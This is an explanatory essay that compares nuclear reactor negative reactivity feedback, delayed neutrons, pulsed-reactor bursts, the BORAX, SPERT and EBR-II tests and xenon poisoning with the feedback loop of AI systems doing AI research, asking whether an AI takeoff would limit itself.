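# Negative reactivity feedback and self-limiting chain reactions as models of bounded AI takeoff

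## Chain reactions in reactors and in AI research

Negative reactivity feedback is the tendency of a nuclear reactor to slow its own chain reaction as its power rises. Higher power heats the core, a hotter core leaves fewer neutrons to split further nuclei, and the power levels off without anyone touching the controls. Artificial intelligence (AI) may have a similar chain reaction. If AI systems can do AI research, they can help build better AI systems, which are then better at the research. A takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up for this reason. Writers have compared thinking machines with nuclear piles since 1950, mostly to suggest that progress could run away. But chain reactions in power plants mostly stay at a constant level for months, so the comparison can also support the more modest forecast that a takeoff will start and then limit itself.

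### Fission and the multiplication factor

A reactor gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei into lighter ones. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three new neutrons, about 2.4 on average. Some of these neutrons escape from the core. Others hit nuclei that absorb them without splitting, including those in the control rods, which operators insert into the core for this purpose. The rest cause new fissions.

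The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. At k = 1, only one of the 2.4 neutrons released by each fission, on average, splits another nucleus, and the reaction holds steady. Physicists call such a reactor critical, and this is the normal state of a running power plant. The reaction grows when k is above 1 (supercritical) and dies out when k is below 1 (subcritical).

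Very small departures from 1 matter because they compound. After n rounds of fission the reaction has changed by a factor of k multiplied by itself n times. Starting from a million fissions per round, the numbers run as follows:

| Rounds of fission | k = 0.999 | k = 1 | k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 368,000 | 1 million | 2.7 million |
| 5,000 | 6,700 | 1 million | 148 million |
| 10,000 | 45 | 1 million | 22 billion |

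How long this takes depends on the generation time, the time from one neutron to the next in the chain. A neutron in a typical core lasts about a thousandth of a second before it escapes or a nucleus absorbs it, so 10,000 rounds would take about ten seconds if nothing intervened.

Since k stays close to 1 in practice, engineers usually work with reactivity, ρ = (k − 1)/k, which measures how far the reactor is from exact balance. They often express it in pcm, or hundred-thousandths, so a k of 1.001 is a reactivity of about +100 pcm and a k of 0.999 is about −100 pcm.

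A subcritical reaction dies out only if no neutrons enter from outside the chain. Real piles have a trickle of such neutrons, for instance from uranium nuclei that split spontaneously. Each one starts a chain that fades after producing an average of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons, including the first. At k = 0.999, a steady trickle therefore produces a neutron population a thousand times larger than it would without multiplication. The population then stays at that level, but fades if the source is removed.

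### Delayed neutrons and the dollar

No operator could control a reactor that multiplied its power by 2.7 every second. Reactors are controllable because about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 fission arrive late. A few fission fragments emit a neutron only after a further radioactive decay, on average about 15 seconds after the fission. The other 99.35% of neutrons, called prompt neutrons, appear almost immediately.

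The delayed neutrons are a small minority, but they account for most of the average generation time. Weighting the two groups by their shares gives 0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 15 seconds, or about a tenth of a second, which is a hundred times the lifetime of a prompt neutron. With that generation time, a k of 1.001 raises the power by 1% per second, so the power doubles in a little over a minute, which is slow enough for motors and people to keep up.

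The averaging works only while the chain reaction needs delayed neutrons to sustain itself. Prompt neutrons alone give a multiplication factor of k × 0.9935. At k = 1.001 this is 0.9945, so the prompt chain alone would die out, and the delayed neutrons make up the difference. If k rises to about 1.0065, the prompt factor reaches 1 and the reactor is prompt critical, meaning the reaction can sustain itself without delayed neutrons. Setting k × (1 − delayed fraction) equal to 1 and solving for the delayed fraction gives (k − 1)/k, which is the reactivity ρ. A reactor therefore becomes prompt critical when its reactivity equals its delayed-neutron fraction.

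Engineers call that amount of reactivity a dollar and a hundredth of it a cent. The physicists Alvin Weinberg and Eugene Wigner credited the terms to their colleague Louis Slotin. The size of a dollar depends on the fuel. In uranium-235 it is 0.0065, so a k of 1.001 is worth about 15 cents. Plutonium-239 yields far fewer delayed neutrons, so the same k is worth 50 cents. Power-plant operators normally keep changes in reactivity within about 20 cents.

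Above one dollar of reactivity, power grows at the speed of the prompt neutrons. Nuclear weapons work in this range, and their designers work hard to keep the material there for as long as possible. But prompt criticality determines only how fast the power rises, not how far. Operators of some research reactors exceed this threshold on purpose. At Pennsylvania State University's Breazeale reactor, they eject a control rod to add $2.72 of reactivity, and the power rises to several thousand times its steady value. In reactors of this design, the pulse lasts a few milliseconds because the fuel removes the added reactivity as it heats up.

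### The AI research loop

In the corresponding AI loop, AI systems do research on AI by proposing ideas, writing code and running experiments. This research produces better software, meaning better training algorithms, data and ways of using a trained model. With better software, the same chips can run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which then do the next round of research. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats this as the first of several loops. In the others, AI designs better chips or builds more of them.

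The argument that such a loop could run away goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good reasoned that a machine far better than humans at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a machine better than itself. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

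There is a gap between those two sentences. Each machine may well design a better one, but the argument doesn't specify how much better, and the conclusion depends on that. If the first successor improves on its maker by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5% and so on, every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than 22% better than the original. Good showed that the loop's output can feed its input, but not that the loop has the equivalent of a k above 1. According to Forethought, progress accelerates if doubling the research input more than doubles the output. Below that threshold the software still improves, but at a slowing rate, whereas the chain reaction in a subcritical pile left to itself dies out.

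Parts of the feedback loop already exist. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) lists cases in which AI found better optimisation methods for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write the code of new AI systems and ran experiments to improve them. So long as people supply much of the direction and many of the ideas, AI multiplies human work somewhat as a subcritical pile multiplies neutrons from an external source. The more dramatic forecasts concern a loop that would keep accelerating without any increase in human effort or other outside input.

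Ord also applies the chain-reaction term "generation time" to AI, where it means the time from one AI system to its improved successor. Forethought puts the main delay in the software loop at about three months, the time needed to train a new leading model, though refinements to an existing model go faster. New chip technology takes many months to reach the data centre, and new chip factories take years to build.

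These delays are enormous by a reactor's standards, so a multiplication factor slightly above one matters much less in AI research than in a pile. In a pile, a difference of a tenth of a percent in the factor separates a fading reaction from one that doubles in about a minute. In AI research, at three months per trip around the loop, a factor of 1.001 would take about 170 years to double the pace of improvement. Doubling it every year would require a factor of about 1.19. A takeoff would therefore need either a factor well above one or a much shorter generation time.

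Generation time also limits how explosive the growth can be. Some equations for AI progress reach infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this cannot happen if each trip around the loop takes at least some fixed minimum time, however large the gain per trip, because only a finite number of trips fit in before any date. Growth can still be very fast. Doubling time, the figure people usually quote, doesn't show how long each trip takes. A loop that doubles its input in one second has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in two, but the first compounds twice as often.

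### How the pile entered writing on AI

The nuclear comparison is older than Good's paper. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) likened a machine that receives an idea to an atomic pile below critical size. The idea, like a neutron entering the pile, causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance would grow until it destroyed the pile, and Turing asked whether anything similar happens in minds or machines.

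Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, turned the simile into an argument about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself and then uses the improvement to improve itself again. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that an AI might make a huge jump in intelligence after passing "some threshold of criticality". *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a blog post from November 2008, developed the argument more fully, using Chicago Pile-1, the first artificial reactor to sustain a chain reaction, as its central example.

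Enrico Fermi's team stacked that pile from layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December 1942, with layer 57 complete, the team drew the last control rod out in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off, as it should in a subcritical pile with a source. In mid-afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. It did, doubling every two minutes for 28 minutes, at a k of 1.0006. (A generation time of a tenth of a second predicts a doubling in just under two minutes, so the delayed neutrons were doing their job.)

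Yudkowsky's lesson was that repeating the same cycle with perfect regularity can still produce an abrupt change. The 57th layer raised the multiplication factor only from 0.9994 to 1.0006, yet the pile behaved very differently than it had with 56. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the analogy is imperfect, because a programmer cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. A self-improving AI would therefore not grow at a smooth, calculable rate as a pile does, but he thought one might still ask what its average multiplication factor is.

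Readers easily confuse this argument with a different one about bombs. Katja Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), written for the forecasting project AI Impacts, separates the two. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. That jump came from moving between two natural sources of energy, chemical and nuclear, with nothing in between. Chemical explosives also work by chain reaction, so the chain reaction cannot explain the jump. Grace considered whether the need for a critical mass might have ruled out small, weak atomic bombs and so made progress look sudden, but found that the dates do not support this explanation. Scientists discovered fission only in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion, and even a gradual rise over those years would have amounted to about a thousand years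 of progress at the old rate. The pile offers a model of how a single AI system could pass quickly from inert to highly reactive, but the history of explosives gives no further reason to expect AI to arrive abruptly.

*Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes Yudkowsky's view that a self-improving AI "should either flatline or blow up" unless diminishing returns happen to follow exactly the right law. The same reasoning is correct for a pile with a fixed multiplication factor, k, where a steady level requires a k of exactly 1. In a working reactor, k can start above 1 and fall as the power rises until it settles at 1, so reaching a steady level doesn't depend on coincidence.

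*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does mention in a parenthesis that a suitably designed pile slows down as it overheats. Its statement that a reactor explodes if k rises 0.65% further is too strong, as the pulsed research reactors show. But it makes two points that any hopeful use of the comparison has to address. First, effects that depend on power can also raise k, and Fermi would have been in serious trouble if an unknown effect of that kind had appeared as the neutron count rose 16,000-fold. Second, "Just because there's a limit somewhere doesn't mean the limit is low," so a process that must stop somewhere may still stop far too late.

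In reactors, some effects reduce k as power rises, and engineers can measure them before they build a reactor. Would AI research have similar effects, and if so, how far would a takeoff go before they slowed it?

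## Doppler broadening and temperature feedback in a reactor

The fastest brake on a reactor comes from uranium-238, which makes up most of the uranium in a power reactor but contributes almost nothing to the chain reaction. Slow neutrons cannot split it, but it can capture neutrons, and it captures more of them when it is hot because of an effect called Doppler broadening.

### Why hot fuel captures more neutrons

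Fission releases neutrons with around two million electronvolts (eV) of energy. Most reactors contain a moderator, a material with light nuclei, such as water, that slows the neutrons to about 0.025 eV, because slow neutrons are far more likely to split uranium-235. As they slow, the neutrons pass through resonances, which are narrow ranges of energy where uranium-238 readily captures them. Capture is rare in the wide gaps between resonances. One of the most important resonances, at 6.67 eV, would be only about 0.03 eV wide if the nuclei were at rest.

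But nuclei in a solid vibrate, and the chance of capture depends on the neutron's speed relative to the nucleus. A 6.67 eV neutron travels at about 36 kilometres per second, while a uranium nucleus at room temperature vibrates at a little under 0.2 kilometres per second. Although this is only half a percent of the neutron's speed, it can shift the energy of the collision by about 1%, or 0.07 eV, which is more than the width of the resonance. A nucleus moving away from a 6.72 eV neutron can therefore capture it, even though the neutron would pass a motionless nucleus. For the same reason, a neutron of exactly 6.67 eV no longer matches the resonance of every nucleus it meets.

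Heating the fuel makes the nuclei vibrate faster, so the peak becomes wider and lower. The spread grows with the square root of the absolute temperature, from about 0.05 eV on either side of the peak at room temperature to about 0.11 eV at 1,200 K. The area under the peak hardly changes.

Capture rises even though the area under the resonance curve stays the same, because of self-shielding. At the centre of the resonance, uranium-238 captures neutrons so readily that the outer layer of a fuel rod removes nearly all of them, and few reach the nuclei inside. When the peak is lower, the rod still captures nearly every neutron at that energy, and the wider resonance also lets it capture more neutrons at neighbouring energies, which used to cross the rod freely.

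A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose that the resonance is a flat-topped block, and that a neutron within its range has a chance of e⁻¹⁰ of crossing the fuel, which is practically zero. Now let heating halve the height of the block and double its width. The chance of crossing rises to e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, so the fuel still captures 99.3% of the neutrons, but over twice the range of energies. Total capture almost doubles. In a layer of fuel a hundred times thinner, where there is no shielding to speak of, the same change would raise capture by only 2.5%. (Real resonances have sloping sides, and halving the height would take roughly a fourfold rise in absolute temperature, so the effect in a working reactor is much gentler.)

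Every additional capture takes a neutron out of the chain reaction, which lowers reactivity. The temperature coefficient is the change in reactivity for each degree of warming. For the Doppler effect in pressurised-water reactors, the most common type of nuclear power plant, the reference site Nuclear Power gives values from −5 to −2 pcm per kelvin. The coefficient stays negative but weakens as the fuel gets hotter, because the resonances widen with the square root of temperature, so each further degree widens them a little less.

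### The slower effects of water and steam

Water provides two more negative feedbacks. When it warms, it expands, leaving less of it between the fuel rods to slow the neutrons. More neutrons then escape or are captured at a uranium-238 resonance. Boiling has the same effect, but much more strongly, because a steam bubble contains hardly any water. Engineers call the bubbles voids, and they measure the two effects with a moderator temperature coefficient and a void coefficient.

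BORAX-I was a small water-cooled reactor that Argonne National Laboratory built in Idaho in 1953. Dietrich's *Experimental Investigation of the Self-Limitation of Power During Reactivity Transients* reports that warming the water by 1 K reduced reactivity by about 13 pcm, and turning 1% of the water in the core into steam reduced it by about 270 pcm. That much steam therefore had the same effect as warming the water by about 20 K. With a Doppler coefficient of −2.5 pcm per kelvin, the fuel would have to warm by more than 100 K to have the same effect.

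Either water coefficient can be positive. Water absorbs some neutrons as well as slowing them, so in a core with more moderator than it needs, losing water can raise the reactivity, as it did at Chernobyl.

Steam reduces reactivity more than Doppler broadening does, but Doppler broadening acts first. Fission fragments carry most of the energy and stop within a tiny fraction of a millimetre, so they heat the fuel itself, and Doppler broadening responds within milliseconds. Heat must then pass through the fuel and its metal cladding before the water warms or boils, which takes seconds in an ordinary power reactor. In a sudden surge, that may be too late. This is why Friant, Bernard and Blaise (2023), in *State of the Art on Doppler Broadening*, describe the Doppler coefficient as the main passive and instantaneous limit on peak power in accidents that add reactivity.

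### Where the power settles

Suppose an operator withdraws a control rod slightly and adds 100 pcm of reactivity to a steady reactor whose fuel has a coefficient of −2.5 pcm per kelvin. This is about 15 cents, well short of a dollar, so the power rises slowly. The fuel warms, and each kelvin cancels 2.5 pcm. After 40 K the whole 100 pcm is gone, k is back at 1, and the power stops rising. (The calculation leaves out the water, which would also warm a little and help.)

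The reactivity and the coefficient fix the temperature, but they do not fix the power. To stay 40 K hotter, the fuel has to produce as much additional heat as it loses by being 40 K hotter, and this depends on the cooling. If 5 megawatts (MW) flow from fuel to water for each kelvin of difference between them, the power settles 200 MW above its old level. With cooling twice as good it settles 400 MW higher, with the fuel at the same temperature. In general:

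rise in temperature = added reactivity ÷ size of the coefficient

rise in power = rise in temperature × heat removed per kelvin

Better cooling therefore weakens the limit on power. A reactor with a strong negative coefficient can still run at very high power if something carries the heat away fast enough. If the cooling fails, the fuel and coolant warm up and the power falls.

The balance also explains why temperature feedback does not shut a reactor down. If the power drops below the settled level, the fuel cools, reactivity rises, and the power climbs again. After a small disturbance, the reactor returns to the same level unless the feedback arrives so late that it causes oscillations.

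### The burst above one dollar

Above one dollar of reactivity, the power rises too quickly for heat to leave the fuel, so cooling no longer determines the outcome and the reactor produces a single burst of power. The standard description of this burst is the Nordheim–Fuchs model, which Ravnik (2026) derives in *Reactor Physics of Pulsing* under the name Fuchs–Hansen.

Let ρₚ be the part of the reactivity above one dollar and ℓ the lifetime of a prompt neutron, which is the generation time of the prompt chain. Without feedback, the power P would grow exponentially:

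dP/dt = (ρₚ/ℓ) × P

Now let α be the size of the fuel's temperature coefficient, C the heat capacity of the fuel and E the energy released so far. All the heat stays in the fuel, so the fuel has warmed by E/C and the reactivity has fallen by αE/C. The equation becomes

dP/dt = (ρₚ − αE/C) × P/ℓ

Power is the rate at which energy appears, so dE/dt = P. Dividing one equation by the other gets rid of time:

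dP/dE = (ρₚ − αE/C)/ℓ

Integrating this from a negligible starting power gives

P = (ρₚE − αE²/2C)/ℓ

Plotted against the energy released, the power follows a parabola. It starts at zero, peaks when E = Cρₚ/α, and is back at zero when E is exactly twice that. Three results follow:

- The final temperature rise is 2ρₚ/α.
- The total energy is 2Cρₚ/α.
- The peak power is Cρₚ²/(2αℓ).

The factor of two arises because the power peaks when the fuel is hot enough to cancel the excess reactivity. The fuel is then heating faster than at any other time, and its temperature keeps rising past that point, which makes the prompt chain subcritical and brings the power down. The fall is symmetric with the rise, so it releases as much energy.

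Doubling the excess doubles the total energy and quadruples the peak power. The neutron lifetime appears only in the peak power. If each generation took half as long, the burst would be twice as high and half as wide, and the fuel would end up equally hot. So the speed of a chain reaction doesn't determine how much energy it releases before it stops itself. That depends on how far it started above the threshold, how strong the brake is and how much heat the fuel can hold. (Plotted against time, the energy released follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which also appears in models of AI growth.)

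The main assumptions behind these results are that the feedback is instantaneous, no heat leaves the fuel during the burst, and delayed neutrons are too few to matter. Ravnik adds that the rod must be fully out before the feedback begins, that α and C must stay constant, and that power must rise and fall together across the whole core. The model fails near its threshold. At a reactivity of exactly one dollar, it gives a burst of zero energy, which is wrong because delayed neutrons would still drive the power up.

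### A two-dollar pulse in a TRIGA

TRIGA reactors come close to meeting these conditions. General Atomics designed them in the 1950s for training and research, and about 60 went into operation worldwide. Edward Teller, who led the design group, wanted a reactor that would settle down undamaged even if someone pulled out all its control rods at once.

The design achieves this mostly without Doppler broadening. The fuel is an alloy of uranium and zirconium hydride, so the hydrogen, which is part of the moderator, heats up with the fuel. Hot hydrogen atoms can pass energy to slow neutrons in steps of 0.14 eV. These faster neutrons travel further and are more likely to leave the fuel rod before they cause a fission. The surrounding water then slows them again, and other materials may absorb them. According to *TRIGA Reactor Characteristics*, a training module from the International Atomic Energy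 Agency, this effect supplies about 65% of the temperature coefficient in rods with steel cladding. Leakage from the core as a whole adds 20%, and Doppler broadening only 15%. The total is around −10 pcm per kelvin, at least twice the Doppler coefficient of a pressurised-water reactor, and the feedback acts just as promptly.

To produce a pulse, operators first bring the reactor to a steady power of about 100 watts. Compressed air then shoots one control rod out of the core in about a tenth of a second. Suppose this adds two dollars. Reasonable inputs for the model are a delayed-neutron fraction of 0.007, a coefficient of −1 × 10⁻⁴ per kelvin, a prompt-neutron lifetime of 40 microseconds and a heat capacity of 80 kilojoules per kelvin. One dollar is 0.007, so the excess above prompt critical is also 0.007, and the formulas give:

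- temperature rise = 2 × 0.007 ÷ 0.0001 = 140 K
- total energy = 80 kJ per kelvin × 140 K = 11.2 megajoules (MJ)
- peak power = 80,000 × 0.007² ÷ (2 × 0.0001 × 0.00004) = 490 MW

For a typical reactor of this kind, the IAEA lists the same delayed fraction and coefficient, and a lifetime of 43 microseconds. It estimates that its values are accurate to about 5%. The heat capacity is harder to specify because it depends on the number of fuel rods and rises with temperature. *Maximum Reactivity Insertion*, a safety analysis for a TRIGA core with newer fuel, uses about 74 kilojoules per kelvin at 20 °C and 100 at 200 °C, so 80 is a reasonable value for a pulse that starts cold.

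The IAEA also reproduces the record of a real pulse, fired on 9 January 2003 with $1.994 of reactivity. It compares with the calculation as follows:

| | Model, $2.00 | Measured, $1.994 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak power | 490 MW | 523 MW |
| Total energy | 11.2 MJ | 12.55 MJ |
| Width at half the peak power | 20 ms | 21.7 ms |
| Shortest time for power to grow by a factor of e | 5.7 ms | 6.4 ms |

With four inputs and no adjustment, the model comes within about 12% on every line. Changing the lifetime to 43 microseconds and the heat capacity to 90 kilojoules per kelvin would bring all four lines within about 4%. Both values are defensible, but choosing them for this reason would be fitting the inputs to the answer, and the uncertainty in the heat capacity alone is larger than the original error.

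Operators avoid the problem by scaling from the last pulse. If a $2.25 pulse peaked at 2,100 MW, a $2.10 pulse should peak at 2,100 × (1.10/1.25)², or about 1,630 MW. Pulses in real fuel also confirm that the neutron lifetime doesn't affect the energy released. One type of TRIGA fuel has a neutron lifetime of about 19 microseconds instead of 39, and the IAEA reports that its pulses are sharper and higher but make the fuel no hotter.

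By the end of the burst, the feedback has removed twice the reactivity inserted above one dollar. A pulse of less than two dollars therefore leaves some positive reactivity, and delayed neutrons carry the power to a steady level. At exactly two dollars, the 140 K temperature rise cancels all the inserted reactivity. A larger pulse leaves the reactor subcritical until the fuel cools, and then the power returns. Ravnik gives both outcomes as the reason operators drop the control rods about five seconds after a pulse.

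Each kilowatt of steady power in a TRIGA uses up a quarter of a cent of reactivity, by the IAEA's rule of thumb, so two dollars would sustain about 800 kilowatts. Adding the same two dollars suddenly produces a peak power about 600 times higher. The feedback is equally strong in both cases, but during the burst it can act only after the heat has built up.

Whether the fuel survives also depends on the hottest spot in the core, not just the average temperature. The hottest fuel in the 2003 pulse reached 259 °C, far above what an average rise of 140 K from room temperature would give. *Maximum Reactivity Insertion* assumes that the hottest spot in its core could warm 3.69 times as much as the average. It therefore limits accidental insertions to $1.90, above which some of the fuel might exceed its safety limit of 1,100 °C. Standard TRIGA fuel, which has a stronger coefficient, has withstood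 many pulses of $4.00, according to the IAEA.

### BORAX-I and SPERT-I: testing to destruction

TRIGA fuel was designed to limit the chain reaction by itself. In the early 1950s it was much less clear whether an ordinary water-cooled reactor would also limit itself. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) credits the idea to the engineer Samuel Untermyer, who thought that steam bubbles would slow a runaway reaction until it died out without help from people or machines. The BORAX-I reactor tested this idea.

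The core stood in an open tank of water, about 1.2 metres wide and 4 metres high, and held up to 30 fuel elements made of thin aluminium-clad plates. The experimenters controlled it from a trailer half a mile away. They brought the reactor to about one watt, then used springs to eject the central control rod from the core. According to Dietrich, the power rose exponentially until the plates were hot enough to boil the water next to them. The steam pushed water out of the core, usually more than necessary, and the power collapsed. In the slower runs with cold water, it then recovered and settled between 1 and 10 MW, where the steam just cancelled the reactivity added by removing the rod. In some faster runs with water already at boiling point, the power never settled, and the reactor "chugged" through repeated surges.

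The experimenters worked up from mild tests to severe ones, ranking them by the reactor's period, the time in which its power grows by a factor of e. In 1953, with boiling water, they reached a period of 5 milliseconds. The reactor still limited itself, but it threw water nine metres into the air and bent its fuel plates. In 1954, with cold water, they went no lower than 13 milliseconds. They then decided to destroy the reactor, since it had served its purpose.

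The experimenters wanted a test that would just begin to melt the fuel. Extrapolating from what Dietrich calls "very meager" data on cold water, they chose a rod worth about 4% in k, and expected the burst to release 80 MJ and melt about 4% of the plates. They fired the rod on 22 July 1954. The power rose with a period of 2.6 milliseconds to a peak of between 13 and 20 gigawatts, and the burst released about 135 MJ. Most of the plates melted. The pressure in the tank passed 400 atmospheres and ruptured it, and the explosion threw the one-tonne control-rod mechanism about nine metres into the air. Fragments of fuel landed up to 90 metres away.

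The burst released about 70% more energy than predicted, and Dietrich attributed the difference to the uncertainty of extrapolating. After he subtracted the energy needed to bring the plates to boiling point, the new result and the milder ones fell roughly on one line. The peak power also agreed with an extrapolation of the earlier curve. The nuclear part of the burst therefore followed much the same pattern as before, but the damage did not, because the extra energy was enough to melt most of the core instead of a few plates.

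Part of the reason was that the feedback depended on water boiling at the surface of the plates, and heat takes time to get there from the middle. In bursts with a period of 15 to 20 milliseconds, the middle of a plate was only a few percent hotter than the surface. At 2.6 milliseconds the difference was more than a factor of two, so the inside could melt before the surface had made enough steam. The Nordheim–Fuchs assumption of instant feedback failed. The burst did end by itself, but only after it had released enough energy to wreck the reactor.

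According to the American Nuclear Society, the SPERT tests (Special Power Excursion Reactor Tests) addressed safety questions that the BORAX reactors had left open. Phillips Petroleum Company ran them in Idaho for the US Atomic Energy Commission. SPERT-I had a similar open tank and a core of aluminium-clad plates. The plates held highly enriched uranium, which contains little uranium-238, so Doppler broadening could provide little negative feedback.

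This time the experimenters approached the limit in smaller steps. The *SPERT I Destructive Test Program Safety Analysis Report* describes a long series of self-limiting bursts with shorter and shorter periods, continuing until the plates first showed minor damage. *Report of the SPERT I Destructive Test Program* (Miller, Sola and McCardell, 1964) states that small parts of the core reached melting temperature in two of the later tests. The destructive test had a period of 3.2 milliseconds. Phillips Petroleum Company's *Quarterly Technical Report, SPERT Project* (1963) states that all 270 fuel plates in the recovered core had melted to some degree.

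In the IAEA's summary of the SPERT results, aluminium plate cores had a narrow margin between fuel damage, at about $2.40 of reactivity, and violent destruction of the core, at $3.60. If energy rises in proportion to the excess above one dollar, as in the Nordheim–Fuchs model, the destructive burst released less than twice the energy of the one that first caused damage. This proportion is only a rough guide, since these cores relied on steam for feedback. Raising reactivity in small, careful steps can locate the point where damage starts, but beyond it the damage grows much faster than the energy.

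### EBR-II without shutdown rods

On 3 April 1986, engineers at Argonne's Idaho site simulated accidents in which a reactor loses cooling rather than gains reactivity. The reactor, Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), used liquid sodium as its coolant and had no moderator. It could produce 62.5 MW of heat, of which about 20 MW became electricity. The engineers ran two tests from full power, both without a scram, the emergency insertion of control rods that normally shuts a reactor down.

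In the morning's test, the engineers cut the power to the coolant pumps. *Benchmark Specifications and Data Requirements for EBR-II Shutdown Heat Removal Tests* (Sumner and Wei, 2012) describes the set-up. The reactor was running at 60 MW, and the main pumps took about 95 seconds to coast to a stop. The engineers had disconnected the motors that move the control rods and bypassed the automatic scram for a loss of flow. A separate scram for high core temperature stayed armed, but they didn't need it. As the flow fell, the sodium in the core heated up, the metal parts of the reactor expanded, more neutrons leaked out and the power dropped. The temperature peaked after about 90 seconds and then fell, while natural circulation carried off the remaining heat.

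In the other test, the pumps in the core kept running, but the engineers stopped the secondary loop that carries heat to the steam generators. The pool of sodium around the reactor warmed up, and so did the sodium entering the core. In *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests*, Planchon, Golden and colleagues (1987) explain the outcome with a simple division. Bringing the reactor from full power to zero added about 30 cents of reactivity, and each degree of warming at the inlet removed about 0.7 cents. A rise of about 42 °C should therefore have shut the reactor down, and it did. The temperature at the top of the core fell from the start.

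Neither test damaged the reactor, and the measured temperatures agreed well with the predictions. This was due in large part to the engineers' preparation. They had run 18 milder loss-of-flow tests, beginning at a sixth of full power, and compared each one with their calculations before going on. They had also measured the feedback directly, by changing the flow by 30% in either direction and watching the power rise and fall with it. Planchon and colleagues concluded that such small, harmless disturbances give a highly reliable indication of how a reactor will behave in a severe loss of cooling. At EBR-II, expansion of the same parts governed both the small tests and the large ones, whereas BORAX-I's designers had extrapolated to conditions where the feedback worked differently.

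Whether the feedback was enough still depended on how quickly the pumps stopped. For the 95-second coastdown, the engineers had calculated that the hottest cladding might reach 802 °C, allowing for uncertainties. In an earlier test from full power, the pumps took 300 seconds to stop, and the corresponding figure was 672 °C because the slower loss of flow gave the feedback more time to reduce the power. If the pumps had stopped much faster at full power, the feedback would not have kept the fuel within its limits, and the reactor would have needed the scram.

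EBR-II also shows that a strong Doppler effect isn't always an advantage. The effect protects a reactor against a surge in power, but it can hold the power up when the cooling fails. As the power falls, the fuel cools and regains the reactivity that Doppler broadening had removed. Oxide fuel conducts heat poorly and runs very hot, so it regains a lot of reactivity, and the coolant must become much hotter to cancel it. EBR-II's metal fuel conducted heat well and ran only slightly hotter than the sodium around it, so it regained little, and a modest rise in the sodium's temperature was enough to keep the reactor shut down.

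The engineers had disconnected the rod motors because their analysis showed that a single control rod moving out of the core during the loss-of-flow test could easily have overwhelmed the feedback. The 1986 tests covered accidents in which a reactor loses its cooling, and Planchon and colleagues left it to later experiments to test accidents that add reactivity.

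## Xenon poisoning and the limits of reactor feedback

Temperature feedback acts quickly and keeps growing as the core gets hotter. In reactors that run on slow neutrons, xenon-135 also reduces reactivity. This fission product absorbs slow neutrons more readily than any other known nucleus, but it takes hours to build up and can remove only a limited amount of reactivity.

### From iodine to xenon

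About 0.3% of fissions produce xenon-135 directly. Another 6% or so produce tellurium-135, which decays into iodine-135 with a half-life of 19 seconds. Iodine-135 absorbs few neutrons, but it decays into xenon-135 with a half-life of 6.57 hours. The xenon-135 then either decays, with a half-life of 9.10 hours, or captures a neutron and becomes xenon-136, which absorbs few neutrons.

The US Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993) gives the capture cross-section of xenon-135 as 2.6 million barns. A cross-section is the effective size of a nucleus as a target for neutrons, and a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. For slow neutrons, xenon-135's capture cross-section is more than 4,000 times as large as uranium-235's fission cross-section.

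Two equations describe the build-up. Let I and X be the amounts of iodine-135 and xenon-135, and F the number of fissions per second. The neutron flux, φ, is the number of neutrons crossing each square centimetre per second, and it rises in proportion to power. Let y and z be the shares of fissions that yield iodine and xenon, a and b the decay rates of the two, and s the cross-section of xenon. Then

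dI/dt = yF − aI

dX/dt = zF + aI − bX − sφX

Fission produces iodine, and decay removes it. Xenon comes partly from fission but mostly from iodine, and it disappears by decay (bX) and by capturing neutrons (sφX). At a steady level both rates of change are zero, so aI = yF and

X = (y + z)F / (b + sφ)

At low flux, sφ is negligible and the xenon rises in proportion to power. At high flux, b is negligible and F is proportional to φ, so the flux cancels and the xenon levels off at a maximum. The xenon as a share of that maximum is φ/(φ + b/s), where b/s is about 8 × 10¹² using the figures above.

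The size of the maximum follows from a simple count. Each xenon nucleus can capture only one neutron before it becomes harmless. A hundred fissions release about 240 neutrons and produce about 6.3 nuclei of xenon-135, so xenon can take at most 6.3 neutrons in 240, or 2.6%. The true effect is slightly larger, because these neutrons have already slowed down without being lost and are worth more than average to the chain reaction. *Effects of 135Xe* (2003), a lecture on Canada's CANDU power reactors, puts the maximum at about 3,000 pcm. On that basis, the steady effect is:

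| Neutron flux | Share of maximum | Reactivity removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 11% | 330 pcm |
| 10¹³ | 55% | 1,650 pcm |
| 10¹⁴ | 92% | 2,770 pcm |
| 10¹⁵ | 99% | 2,980 pcm |

If xenon alone limited the reaction, a reactor with 1,650 pcm of excess reactivity would balance at a flux of 10¹³ neutrons/cm²/s, one with 2,770 pcm at 10¹⁴, and one with 2,980 pcm at 10¹⁵. Above 3,000 pcm, xenon could not balance the excess at any power. If the excess is 4,000 pcm, something else has to cancel at least 1,000 pcm, which would take 400 K of warming at a Doppler coefficient of −2.5 pcm per kelvin. In a CANDU at full power, the xenon is already about 95% saturated, so it would barely counter a further rise in power.

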